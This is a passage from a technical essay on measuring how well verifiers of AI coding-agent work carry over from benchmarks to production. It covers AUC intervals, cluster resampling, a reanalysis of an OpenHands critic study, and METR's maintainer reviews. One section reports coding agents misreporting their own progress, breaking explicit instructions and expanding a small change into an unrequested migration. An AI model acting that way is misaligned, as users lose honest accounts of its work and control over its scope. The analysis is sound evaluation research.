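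SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (s − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (f − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (s × f)}

Q1 is the probability that two random successes both score higher than the same random failure. Q2 is the probability that one random success scores higher than two random failures. A team can estimate both from its data or use the approximations

Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

These come from one assumed shape for the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes gave similar standard errors.

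Suppose A is 0.65, with 50 successes and 50 failures. Then Q1 is 0.481, Q2 is 0.512 and the standard error is 0.055. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.54 to 0.76. With 200 of each, it narrows to 0.60 to 0.70. For the six traces at the start of this section, the interval would run from 0.28 to 1.16, but AUC can't exceed 1. The symmetric interval is unreliable in very small samples and when A is close to 1.

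The precision of the estimate depends largely on the number of cases with the rarer outcome. With 1,000 successes and 20 failures, the standard error is 0.055, the same as with 50 of each. A production test set of mostly merged code may therefore be much less informative than its size suggests.

Comparing two AUCs takes even more data. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 158 successes and 158 failures in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.80 and 0.70. Detecting a difference between 0.75 and 0.70 takes 652 of each.

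A result close to 0.5 also needs an interval, because it could mean either that the verifier is useless or that the test was too small. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate the smallest AUC that a test can distinguish from 0.5 with 80% probability as 0.5 + 2.8 × SE, where SE is the standard error. With a standard error of 0.05, that AUC is 0.64, so the test could easily miss a modestly useful verifier. Srinivasan and colleagues require the whole 90% interval to fall within a narrow band, such as 0.45 to 0.55, to support a claim that a predictor is no better than chance.

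### Resampling whole conversations

The Hanley–McNeil formula assumes that every trace is independent, but production segments from the same conversation are not, because they share a user, a repository, usually a backbone and often a merge label. The 1,547 segments in Wang and colleagues' production test set come from only 386 conversations.

If every segment in a test set appeared four times instead of once, the AUC wouldn't change and the team would have learned nothing new. But the formula would give about half the standard error. Segments from one conversation aren't exact copies, so the effect is smaller, but the formula still makes the result look too precise.

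The cluster bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole conversations:

1. Draw conversations at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test set.
2. Include every segment of each conversation drawn. If a conversation comes up twice, include its segments twice.
3. Compute the AUC on the resulting set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the AUCs as the 95% interval.

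Suppose the test set has three conversations, with two segments in A, one in B and three in C. Drawing A, A and C gives seven segments. Another draw may leave out A. The spread of the AUC across draws shows how much it depends on which conversations were sampled.

If several conversations contribute to one pull request, the team should resample pull requests instead. If the verifier is meant to work on new repositories, the team should resample repositories, as Srinivasan and colleagues do for their pooled results. Resampling these larger units usually gives wider intervals. With only a few repositories, the bootstrap is unreliable, and the team needs data from more repositories rather than more segments from the same ones.

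### Comparing benchmark and production results

For a fair comparison, the team runs the verifier with the same weights, prompt and scoring formula on a benchmark set and a production set, neither of which the verifier was trained on. If the team adjusts the prompt or threshold after seeing production results, it needs new production data for the final test.

The input format should also be the same, including the tool descriptions, the order of messages and the treatment of long traces. Wang and colleagues' critic reads at most 64,000 tokens and drops the beginning of anything longer, which is where the user's request normally is. More than a tenth of production segments exceed that limit. If benchmark traces are shorter, a difference in AUC may partly reflect this truncation. The team can check by reporting results separately for traces that fit and traces that don't.

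The pairs should also be comparable. If production has one attempt per request, the team should draw one attempt per benchmark task for the pooled AUC and report the within-task AUC separately. It should also report the request-only baseline for both sets, because a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty could give a higher AUC than a company's more uniform requests, even if the verifier judges the work equally well in both.

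For each set, the team should report the number of successes and failures, along with the AUC, ECE and precision at the planned threshold, each with an interval. To get an interval for the drop in AUC, the team repeatedly resamples benchmark tasks and production conversations separately and subtracts one AUC from the other each time. It shouldn't rely on whether the two AUC intervals overlap, because the AUCs can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. When comparing two verifiers on the same sessions, it should use the same resamples for both so that much of the random variation cancels out.

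The team should also break the results down by backbone and by type of task, such as bug fixes, new features and refactoring. An overall AUC of 0.70 might come from 0.70 on every backbone, or from 0.80 on one and 0.50 on another. These groups will be small, and in a dozen comparisons one may look unusual by chance. The team should choose the groups in advance, report a confidence interval for each, and treat a surprising result as a reason to collect more labels for that group.

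## What happened when a benchmark-trained critic met production outcomes

Wang and colleagues appear to have published the only test of a benchmark-trained verifier on labelled production sessions. Their benchmark-trained critic couldn't distinguish successful segments from failed ones, while several critics trained partly on production data could. The experiment doesn't establish that the benchmark-trained critic is worse than random or that production training is necessary, though OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) claims both.

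### The experiment

Wang and colleagues built all the critics in the study from Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, by adding an output layer that gives a success score directly. They trained one critic solely on their 4,238 SWE-Gym trajectories, using unit-test results as labels, and six others on production segments as well. Some of the six learned only from success labels. The rest also learned to predict 24 rubric features, which are behaviours, such as insufficient testing, that another language model had marked as present or absent in each segment.

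The production test set has 1,547 segments with a merge label, and 1,083 of them also have a survival label. The benchmark-only critic had an AUC of 0.48 on the merge labels and 0.45 on the survival labels. The critic's SWE-bench results are identical in both rows of the results table, so the two AUCs evidently come from one model scored on overlapping segments and aren't independent failures.

For comparison, the team also ran the critics on SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had each attempted all 500 tasks four times. The benchmark-only critic had an AUC of 0.59 there.

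| Critic | Production label | AUC | F1 | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | Merge | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Benchmark only | Survival | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Best with production data | Merge | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Best with production data | Survival | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The last column is calculated as 2p / (1 + p), where p is the success rate, about 75% for merges and 54% for survival. These rates follow from the benchmark-only critic's precision, since its recall was 1.00 on both labels. Its F1 is the same as that of a critic that accepts every segment.

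The best production-trained critics do only slightly better on this measure. The one with an AUC of 0.69 accepted 87% of the successes with a precision of 0.60, so it also accepted about 68% of the failures.

Wang and colleagues don't give the threshold behind these F1 figures, but they probably picked the one that gave each critic its highest F1. A threshold of 0.5 is unlikely. They used 0.5 in a separate early-stopping test on SWE-bench, where the benchmark-only critic went through an average of 5.12 attempts out of a possible eight. It must have rejected many of them, yet its reported recall on SWE-bench is 0.99. If a critic can't separate successes from failures, the threshold that gives the highest F1 accepts almost everything, so the critic's F1 will be close to the value from accepting everything, however bad its ranking is.

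### Is the critic worse than chance?

The Hanley–McNeil standard error is 0.017 for the merge AUC of 0.48 (1,160 successes and 387 failures) and 0.018 for the survival AUC of 0.45 (585 successes and 498 failures). If every segment were independent, only the survival AUC would be reliably below 0.5, because the confidence interval for the merge AUC would include 0.5.

But the 1,547 segments come from only 386 conversations, or about four each. A common approximation for clustered data multiplies the standard error by

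√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of segments per conversation, and ρ measures how similar the segments of one conversation are in what they contribute to the AUC. The segments are independent if ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, a conversation with four segments carries no more information than one with a single segment, and the standard error is twice what it would be if ρ were 0.

| Label | AUC | 95% interval if ρ = 0 | 95% interval if ρ = 1 |
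|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
| Survival | 0.45 | 0.42 to 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

The survival intervals are calculated as if the 1,083 segments were spread evenly over all 386 conversations, or about 2.8 each. On that assumption, the interval reaches 0.5 once ρ is above roughly 0.6. It reaches 0.5 at a lower ρ if some conversations are much longer than others, or if fewer than 386 have survival labels.

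So the merge result gives no good evidence that the critic is worse than chance, and the survival result is borderline. Settling the question would take a bootstrap over whole conversations, which requires the original data. Wang and colleagues use the phrase "near random" in their introduction, and that is a better description.

### Is it far worse than the production-trained critics?

This claim is much better supported. The gap on survival labels is 0.69 − 0.45 = 0.24. Assuming the two critics' errors are unrelated, the 95% interval for the gap is about 0.16 to 0.32, even if ρ is 1 for both critics. The merge gap of 0.16 is less well supported, but its interval under the same assumptions, 0.07 to 0.25, also excludes zero.

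The AUC of 0.69 is probably slightly too high, because the best of four survival-trained critics was chosen and scored on the same test set. The version trained only on survival labels, without rubric features, had an AUC of 0.65, which still leaves a gap of 0.20.

Training on production data didn't guarantee a working critic, though. Wang and colleagues compare the benchmark-only result with "0.64–0.69 for critics trained with real-world data", but that range leaves out three of their six production-trained critics, which had AUCs of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.58. The first two are close enough to 0.5 that clustering could explain the difference. They were trained on the same production segments as the best critic, and differed from it mainly in how code survival was converted into a training target.

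The results also don't show that survival labels train better critics than merge labels. OpenHands compares an AUC of 0.69 for survival with 0.58 for merges, but the team scored each critic only against the kind of label it was trained on, and survival may be easier to predict than merging. For the critics trained without rubric features, the two AUCs are almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. Every survival-labelled test segment also has a merge label, so the team could score all the critics against both labels on the same 1,083 segments.

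The test set also doesn't look like a random sample, though the team describes it as a held-out share of about 20% of the labelled segments. At most 54% of its survival-labelled segments, or about 585, kept all their code. At least 3,673 segments in the whole dataset did, so the share in the training set must be at least 72%. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance, even allowing for clustering. The gap doesn't invalidate the comparison, because AUC doesn't depend on the success rate, but the held-out conversations may differ from the others in other ways too.

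### Why did it choose worse than random on SWE-bench?

Wang and colleagues report a second failure, on the benchmark itself. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the benchmark-only critic's top-ranked attempt of eight succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. This loss of 12.3 points is about 18 tasks, or 3.6 percentage points on the full set of 500. With 148 tasks the standard error is about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss.

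The critic's pooled AUC of 0.59 may reflect only how easy the tasks were. That would explain a selection no better than random, but the critic's selection was much worse than random.

One possible reason is that the critic gives higher scores to the weaker backbone's work. The critic did 3.9 points better than random when choosing among four attempts by Sonnet, but 8.8 points worse when choosing among four by Opus. When the team combined both sets of attempts, the critic did 12.3 points worse than random, a bigger loss than with Opus alone.

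To test this idea, suppose that Sonnet's attempts succeeded 45% of the time on the 148 tasks and Opus's 71%, which averages 58%. Suppose also that the critic always prefers a Sonnet attempt and otherwise chooses at random. Given two attempts drawn from the eight, it picks Opus only when both are by Opus, which happens 3 times in 14. Its success rate is then

(11/14) × 45% + (3/14) × 71% = 50.6%

The rate would be 45.4% with four attempts and 45% with eight. The actual figures were 49.2%, 44.2% and 45.6%. The 45% is a guess chosen to match the last figure, but the same guess also comes close to the other two.

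Results from one of the production-trained critics support the same conclusion. It did slightly better than random on each backbone (by 1.8 and 0.4 points) but lost the same 12.3 points on the combined set. A preference for the weaker backbone would explain this, and no other explanation is apparent.

If this explanation is right, part of the selection failure comes from mixing two agents, and a team that uses a single backbone wouldn't have that problem. Mixing agents wouldn't explain the loss on Opus alone. Benchmark-only training may not explain that loss either, since the critic trained on production survival labels without rubric features lost almost as much on Opus (8.1 points).

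A similar preference could also have lowered the production AUCs. Wang and colleagues don't break down the production results by backbone, so nobody outside the team can check.

In the early-stopping test, the benchmark-only critic did 12.9 points better than random, even though a critic that favours the weaker backbone should have done badly there too. The result may depend on which attempt the procedure submits when none clears the threshold, which the paper doesn't specify.

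### Are production data necessary?

The benchmark-only critic had only 4,238 trajectories to train on, while the best production-trained critic could also learn rubric features from 150,290 production segments. Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained on fewer than about 5,000 trajectories can make worse choices as the number of attempts to choose from grows, even on benchmark tasks. The small training set could therefore have caused some of the failures that the team attributes to the difference between benchmarks and real use.

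This objection is stronger for the selection result than for the production AUCs. Shum and colleagues also tested the verifier that Pan and colleagues had trained on 2,636 SWE-Gym trajectories. When it selected from 32 attempts by one open agent, its choice succeeded 51.2% of the time, slightly less than the 51.6% for a single attempt. But its AUC was 0.776, almost the same as the 0.783 for SWE-RM, which was trained on about 100,000 trajectories. The two verifiers differ in more than data, but the comparison suggests that a small training set can hurt selection while leaving AUC mostly unchanged.

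The training set of the production-trained critic without rubric features is also closer in size to that of the benchmark-only critic. It added 4,266 survival labels to the benchmark trajectories, which roughly doubled the labelled data. This critic's production AUC was 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the benchmark-only critic. Doubling the data would rarely have such a large effect if the new examples were similar to the old ones.

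There is also independent evidence of a real difference between the settings. Wang and colleagues found that an incomplete implementation lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points on SWE-bench but made almost no difference in production. Training on a larger benchmark would make a verifier rely more confidently on such signs, which wouldn't help where they don't predict the outcome.

So the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole production gap. The quality and variety of the benchmark data might explain more of it. SWE-Gym covers only 11 Python repositories, and the critic trained on it was weak even on SWE-bench. Its AUC of 0.59 was only 0.09 above chance, so even a small drop would bring it to chance. The experiment shows that one small, narrowly trained verifier failed in production, but not how a good benchmark-trained verifier would do.

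Later benchmark results give some reason to take that possibility seriously. *Before the Rollout Ends* tested existing verifiers on SWE-bench Verified with two newer backbones and a different scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Choosing among eight attempts with SWE-RM raised the success rate from 58.6% to 61.6% on one backbone and from 64.5% to 67.6% on the other. The production-trained OpenHands critic did no better than random on the first (58.4%) and slightly worse than random on the second (62.0%). These differences are small for a test with 500 tasks, and all the labels came from unit tests, so the results can't show how either verifier would do with real users. But they suggest that broad benchmark training can carry over to a new scaffold at least as well as training on one company's production data.

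The production-trained critics may also have benefited from being tested on repositories and users that were in their training data. No conversation appears in both the training and the test data, but the team doesn't report separating repositories or users. A critic trained on a project's earlier sessions might learn how often its maintainers merge changes, or which kinds of request they tend to abandon. Many of the rejections that Peralta and colleagues examined were for workflow reasons, and learning to predict those would raise a critic's AUC on merge labels without making it better at judging code. The benchmark-only critic couldn't learn these patterns from its training data, and a critic trained on OpenHands sessions would lose the advantage at a new company.

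All the production evidence also comes from one product with one scaffold, and from critics built on a single 4-billion-parameter model. A larger model might learn more general signs of success from the same benchmark data.

### The experiment that would settle it

Two comparisons are missing, and OpenHands already has most of what it would need for both.

The first comparison is between training sets of equal size. The team could draw 4,238 of the 4,266 survival-labelled production training segments to match the size of the SWE-Gym set. It would train the same starting model on each set with the same method and number of steps, and repeat this with several random seeds. Both sets should have the same share of successes. Because SWE-Gym covers so few repositories, the team should also train a version on production segments from only a few. The test segments should come from repositories that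 none of the critics has seen. If the production-trained critic still performs clearly better, neither the amount of data nor familiarity with the projects can explain the difference.

The second comparison would score a strong benchmark-trained verifier on the same production segments. Candidates include SWE-RM and the verifier by Hu and Chong, which was trained on about 119,000 trajectories. Those trajectories were all produced with the OpenHands scaffold, so a change of scaffold wouldn't confound the result. If such a verifier reached an AUC of around 0.65, production data would be useful but not necessary. If it stayed near 0.5 despite doing well on benchmark runs, more benchmark data of the same kind would be unlikely to help.

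The existing test set is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.58 for survival labels. This holds even if segments from the same conversation are completely dependent, in which case the standard error of the AUC is about 0.03.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published either comparison, or a replication or rebuttal of the original result. Hu and Chong cite the OpenHands study, but they tested their own verifier only on benchmark trajectories, and none of their planned evaluations uses production outcomes.

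Outsiders can't rerun the original experiment because OpenHands's release doesn't include the test segments or the benchmark-only critic. It includes one production-trained critic, available on Hugging Face, with links to the rubric definitions and prompts. But Hu and Chong have published their model's weights, so any team with about a thousand labelled segments could run the second comparison on its own data, using the probability the model assigns to YES as the score.

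## Finding out what has shifted

Wang and colleagues measured a large gap between benchmark and production, but their experiment couldn't show what caused it. The cause matters because more varied training data may help if production sessions are unfamiliar to the verifier, but not if success means something different in production.

A pure base-rate shift leaves AUC unchanged, so a fall in AUC must have another cause. The possible causes are unfamiliar traces, a different meaning of success, and label errors in the benchmark or production data. Several may be present at once, so the most useful tests change one and keep the rest fixed.

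### How live sessions differ from benchmark runs

A benchmark run starts with one detailed request, nearly always for a bug fix or a new feature. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) compares such tasks with 4,782 sessions from engineers using JetBrains code editors. A language model sorted about 14,000 user messages into 16 types. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%, while the same two types account for 93.8% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench. The engineers' other messages included requests to plan a change, review code, run a command or answer a question.

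Many live sessions are as short as a benchmark run. Half of the JetBrains sessions (50.9%) had a single user message, and only 33% had three or more. The messages were brief, averaging about 31 words for the first and 16 to 19 for later ones. A verifier can't interpret a follow-up such as "now do the same for minutes" without the earlier conversation.

Sessions tend to be longer in command-line tools than in code editors. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories and found a median of five user messages on the command line and three in editors. The longest 5% of sessions had at least 59 messages on the command line and 25 in editors. Session length also varied by agent, with a median of one message for Codex and eight for OpenCode.

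Benchmark runs also contain no user corrections, because no user is present. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Tang and colleagues counted far fewer problems, about 0.05 per user turn on the command line and 0.13 in editors. Yet more than two thirds of their command-line sessions came from an earlier release of the same dataset.

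Most of this difference probably comes from definitions. Baumann and colleagues count a prompt as a correction if the user changes direction, even when the agent did nothing wrong. Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only if quotations from the session show that the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant. A second check discarded 46% of their candidates. One breakdown can also span several turns. A team that compares its own pushback rate with a published one should first confirm that both rates count the same thing.

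The content of users' objections is more informative than their frequency. Tang and colleagues examined 16,118 breakdowns and found that the agent broke an explicit instruction in 38%, misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported its own progress in 23%. Only 18% involved faulty code, and some breakdowns fell into more than one category. Unit tests can catch faulty code, but they rarely show that an agent turned a small database change into a full migration nobody had asked for.

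Misreported progress is a particular danger for a verifier that reads the agent's account of its work. If the agent says an upload succeeded and the user then replies that it didn't, a verifier that gives its score before the reply has only the agent's claim as evidence. These figures probably undercount faulty code, because developers may fix small bugs themselves without mentioning them in the chat.

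All three datasets have sampling limits.

| Source | Sessions | Share with three or more user messages | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slinko and colleagues | 4,782 in JetBrains editors | 33% | One company's products; user messages only; three classifiers agreed on 76% of labels on average, with no human-labelled test set |
| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 from 707 repositories | 70% in a sample of 1,000 | Developers who chose public logging; abandoned work often missing; 69% of sessions from Claude Code |
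| Tang and colleagues | 20,574, including 5,785 from Baumann and colleagues | 52% in a sample of 1,000 from its larger source | Public logs only; counts only problems that users mentioned |

Slinko and colleagues calculated the last two percentages by running their own method on samples of the public data. They also found a different mix of tasks. For example, running commands and planning dominated the longer sessions from Baumann and colleagues' dataset. A team therefore can't assume that another product's figures describe its own users. The figures also go out of date quickly. Between April and September 2026, the share of agent-written lines that reached a commit in Baumann and colleagues' data rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, as the dataset tripled in size and its mix of agents changed.

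These comparisons show that inputs differ, but not that the difference lowers a verifier's AUC. To test that, a team can measure AUC separately on the production segments that most resemble benchmark runs. These are first requests for a bug fix or feature, in a language the benchmark covers, with a trace short enough for the verifier to read in full. If the AUC is close to the benchmark figure on these segments and lower on the others, unfamiliar inputs are the likely cause. If it is low on these segments too, the team should look for another cause.

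The variety of task types is a poor explanation for why OpenHands' benchmark-only critic failed. Questions and plans rarely lead to a pull request, so few would have entered the test set. Other differences in the inputs, such as programming languages, short requests and long conversations, could still have contributed.

### When the trace doesn't fit

The OpenHands critic's limit of 64,000 tokens cuts off the start of longer traces. The average production segment in Wang and colleagues' data has 38,000 tokens, but one in ten has at least 69,000 and so loses at least its first 5,000.

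The input normally begins with descriptions of the agent's tools, followed by the user's request. Cutting a little from the start may remove only tool descriptions, but cutting more removes the request too. The critic's input still shows that the agent rewrote the duration parser and that the tests passed, but not that the user asked for a one-line change.

A simple calculation limits how much damage this can do. Suppose 12% of segments are too long and the verifier has an AUC of 0.75 on the rest. Both traces in a random pair fit the window with probability 0.88², or 0.77. If every other pair came out at random, the overall AUC would be

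0.77 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.69

Truncation could therefore lower a good verifier's performance by several points, but it wouldn't reduce it to chance. That would happen only if truncation made failures score consistently higher than successes whenever a long trace was involved.

The cleanest test is to remove the first 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens from each benchmark trace and score the traces again. The patches and labels stay the same, so any fall in AUC comes from the missing text. The team can also rescore its long production traces after cutting text from the middle and keeping the request. If that raises the AUC, losing the request was part of the problem.

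### When the same patch gets a different verdict

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the effect of changing only the standard for success. It took patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and asked maintainers of the same projects whether they would merge them.

Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three Python projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches were written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an agent had written a patch, and METR asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests.

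Because maintainers can reject good code, METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So they rejected about 61% of the patches that passed, or 42% after adjusting for noise. METR describes the adjusted result as roughly half.

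The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human patches. The 95% interval around the 68% baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognized the human patches as code their project already contained, which would raise the baseline and lower the agents' adjusted scores.

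METR doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would merge. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the problems. Newer models might also do better.

A change of standard on this scale would lower the AUC of a verifier that predicts test results perfectly from 1 to about 0.77, assuming, as METR does, that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. On the unadjusted figures, about 45% of the patches that maintainers would reject had passed the tests. The verifier gives those patches the same score as the ones maintainers would accept, and it scores the other rejected patches lower, so its AUC against the maintainers' verdicts is 1 − 0.45 / 2.

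The same shift lowers a weak verifier's AUC by less than a strong one's. OpenHands' benchmark-only critic had an AUC of 0.59 against SWE-bench test results. If its scores reflect only a patch's chance of passing the tests, its AUC against maintainers' judgments would be 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.55, or about 0.55, which is still above chance.

The effect is much larger among patches that pass their tests. A perfect predictor of test results gives all of them the same score, so its AUC on them is exactly 0.5. Production may be closer to this case. If an agent runs the project's tests and keeps working until they pass, the good and bad patches that remain differ mostly in ways the tests don't measure.

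Standards also seem to vary from one project to another. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so these differences could reflect how strict the individual reviewers were rather than the projects' standards.

A company can run a small version of this study by asking its own engineers to judge about 100 benchmark patches that passed their tests and a similar number that failed, with some human patches mixed in. It then measures the verifier's AUC on the agents' patches, once against the test results and once against the engineers' verdicts. A large difference between the two AUCs can't come from unfamiliar inputs, because both are measured on the same traces.

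### Benchmark labels can be wrong too

Maintainers sometimes reject a passing patch because the tests missed a bug, rather than because they apply a different standard. METR asked for the main reason behind each rejection, and reviewers said that some patches that had passed the tests failed to fix the issue or broke other code. In those cases, the benchmark's label was wrong by its own standard. Rejections for code quality, such as verbose code or a disregard for the project's conventions, are better evidence that maintainers define success differently.

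The balance between functional faults and code quality problems depends on the agent. More passing patches had faulty functionality with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the next two Anthropic models, the main change was in how often code quality was the problem, and GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models. A verifier trained on one agent's test results may therefore learn from a different set of errors than one trained on another's.

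Tests can also fail good patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on one issue (3.7%). With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. Humans had also screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that reject valid fixes, so the rate may be higher in training sets without such screening. These errors are easy to overlook because a task whose tests reject every correct patch looks like one that is too hard for any agent to solve.

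Benchmark errors can make the measured gap either smaller or larger. Random errors in the benchmark's test set lower the AUC measured there and hide part of the gap. Consistent errors can raise that AUC and widen the measured gap. If the tests always miss the same kind of bug, a verifier trained on their results learns to ignore it, and the benchmark counts the verifier's approval of code with that bug as correct.

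To look for these errors, engineers can read the benchmark failures that the verifier scored highest and the successes that it scored lowest. This finds errors quickly but exaggerates how common they are, so the team needs a random sample to estimate the error rate and its effect on AUC.

### Signs of failure that stop predicting failure

The most direct evidence of what a benchmark-trained verifier might misread comes from Wang and colleagues' 24 rubric features, which OpenAI's o3 model marked in each trace. For every feature, they calculated

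Δ = P(success | feature present) − P(success | feature absent)

The table gives Δ in percentage points for six kinds of agent behaviour.

| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood intention | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Looping | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Insufficient debugging | −18 | −15 | +2 |
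| Insufficient analysis | −15 | −15 | −4 |

It is reasonable for a verifier trained on SWE-Gym to lower its score for a trace that contains unfinished work or a loop, meaning that the agent repeated the same failed action at least three times. In production, penalizing loops would be slightly harmful, and penalizing unfinished work would be useless.

The evidence that the looping penalty disappeared is much stronger than the evidence that looping became a good sign. Only 47 SWE-bench runs contained loops, but SWE-Gym, with 198, shows almost the same effect. In production, 487 segments contained loops. If these segments were independent, the 95% interval around +6 would run from about +2 to +10. If segments from the same conversation are strongly related, as they may be, the interval could widen to about −2 to +14, which includes zero. Both intervals are far from −20.

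Looping is also too rare for its reversal to explain a low AUC. Suppose a verifier did nothing except give a lower score to traces with a certain feature. Its AUC would be

AUC = 0.5 − Δ × π(1 − π) / (2p(1 − p))

Here π is the share of traces with the feature, p is the overall success rate and Δ is written as a fraction. Looping appears in about 3% of the production test segments. With a Δ of +0.06 and a success rate of 75%, a verifier that penalized only looping would have an AUC of 0.495.

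Common signs that no longer predict success matter more. If a quarter of benchmark runs are incomplete and half of all runs succeed, a Δ of −0.21 means that incompleteness alone gives an AUC of 0.58. In production, where Δ is +0.01, incompleteness has almost no predictive value. The rubric results therefore fit a critic that ranks runs almost at random better than one that ranks them in reverse.

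#### Why the signs might fail

One explanation is noise in the production labels. Let e₁ be the share of true failures that get a success label, and e₂ the share of true successes that get a failure label. If these errors have nothing to do with the feature, then

measured Δ = true Δ × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

Random label noise shrinks every effect by the same factor, and can't make a negative effect positive unless the labels are wrong more often than right. Misunderstood intention kept about a fifth of its SWE-bench effect in production, and insufficient analysis kept about a quarter. At that rate, incomplete implementation should still have a Δ of −4 to −6, but the measured value is +1. Labels this noisy would also limit a perfect verifier to an AUC of around 0.6, but OpenHands' best production-trained critics reached 0.64 on merges and 0.69 on survival. Random noise may explain part of the change,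 but probably not all of it.

A better explanation for incomplete work is the way the proxies treat longer sessions. Suppose the agent fixes the duration parser to handle hours but not minutes, and the user asks for the rest in the next message. The first segment is incomplete, but if the project merges the final result, the merge label marks both segments as successes. Code survival doesn't correct this, because it measures only the lines the agent wrote, not the ones it should have written. If the user keeps the code that handles hours, the first segment's survival is 1.

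Missing labels could explain the result for looping. Every SWE-bench run gets a label, even if the agent loops until it gives up. In production, such a segment may never lead to a commit, in which case it drops out of the analysis. The remaining loops are the ones the agent escaped, possibly on long tasks that the user cared enough about to finish.

Users may also really have different values. Someone who asked for a first draft may be happy with unfinished functions that would fail a hidden test. They may not mind how many times the agent repeated a command if the final patch is good.

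The features may not mean quite the same thing in the two settings either. In production, o3 could also read the user's next message, if there was one, and a complaint could lead it to mark a problem it would otherwise have missed. Wang and colleagues tested whether their critic could reproduce o3's marks, but they don't report comparing those marks with human judgements. They also don't state whether the production column uses merge or survival labels.

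Three checks would help separate these explanations:

- Repeat the analysis on pull requests that came from a single segment. If incomplete work again predicts failure, later segments were hiding its effect.

- Compare traces of similar length. If looping stops looking beneficial, the +6 came from the kinds of task on which agents loop.

- Ask people to judge 100 segments with a feature and 100 without it, drawn from all segments and not only those with a proxy label. With success rates near 50%, this has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. If a large penalty returns, the proxies or the missing labels were at fault. If it doesn't, users probably do judge the work differently.

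Only the last result would show that the verifier needs a new standard of success. The others call for better labels.

### What reweighting can and can't repair

If production inputs differ from benchmark inputs, a team can give more weight to the benchmark traces that look most like production. This can correct for input shift without production labels, but not for a change in what counts as success.

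Let B stand for the benchmark and P for production. L(f(x), y) is the loss, or penalty, when the verifier f gives trace x a certain score and the true label is y. The verifier's average loss in production is

R_P(f) = Σₓ P_P(x) Σ_y P_P(y | x) L(f(x), y)

In a pure input shift, P_P(y | x) = P_B(y | x). Making that substitution, then multiplying and dividing by P_B(x), gives

R_P(f) = Σₓ P_B(x) w(x) Σ_y P_B(y | x) L(f(x), y)

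where w(x) = P_P(x) / P_B(x). Everything on the right except the weight comes from labelled benchmark data, and estimating the weight takes only unlabelled traces from both settings.

If success means something different in production, P_P(y | x) no longer equals P_B(y | x), and the substitution is invalid. The team could still train on the weighted data, but a trace's weight multiplies its entire loss, whichever label it has. The weight changes how much the trace matters in training, but not which score is best for it. With the usual loss functions, that score is P_B(success | x), the probability of success under the benchmark's definition, and the production probability, P_P(success | x), is never used in the calculation.

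A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose a benchmark has 900 short traces, of which 70% succeed, and 100 long ones, of which 40% succeed. In production, 40% of traces are short and 60% are long. The weights are 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 for short traces and 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 for long ones. The weighted success rate is

0.9 × 0.44 × 70% + 0.1 × 6 × 40% = 52%

This is the correct rate if long traces also succeed 40% of the time in production. But suppose users reject more of them because the patches are tedious to review, so that only 20% succeed. The true rate is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. The weighted benchmark data still give 52%, and whatever weights are chosen, a verifier trained on these data learns to score a typical long trace 0.4 instead of 0.2.

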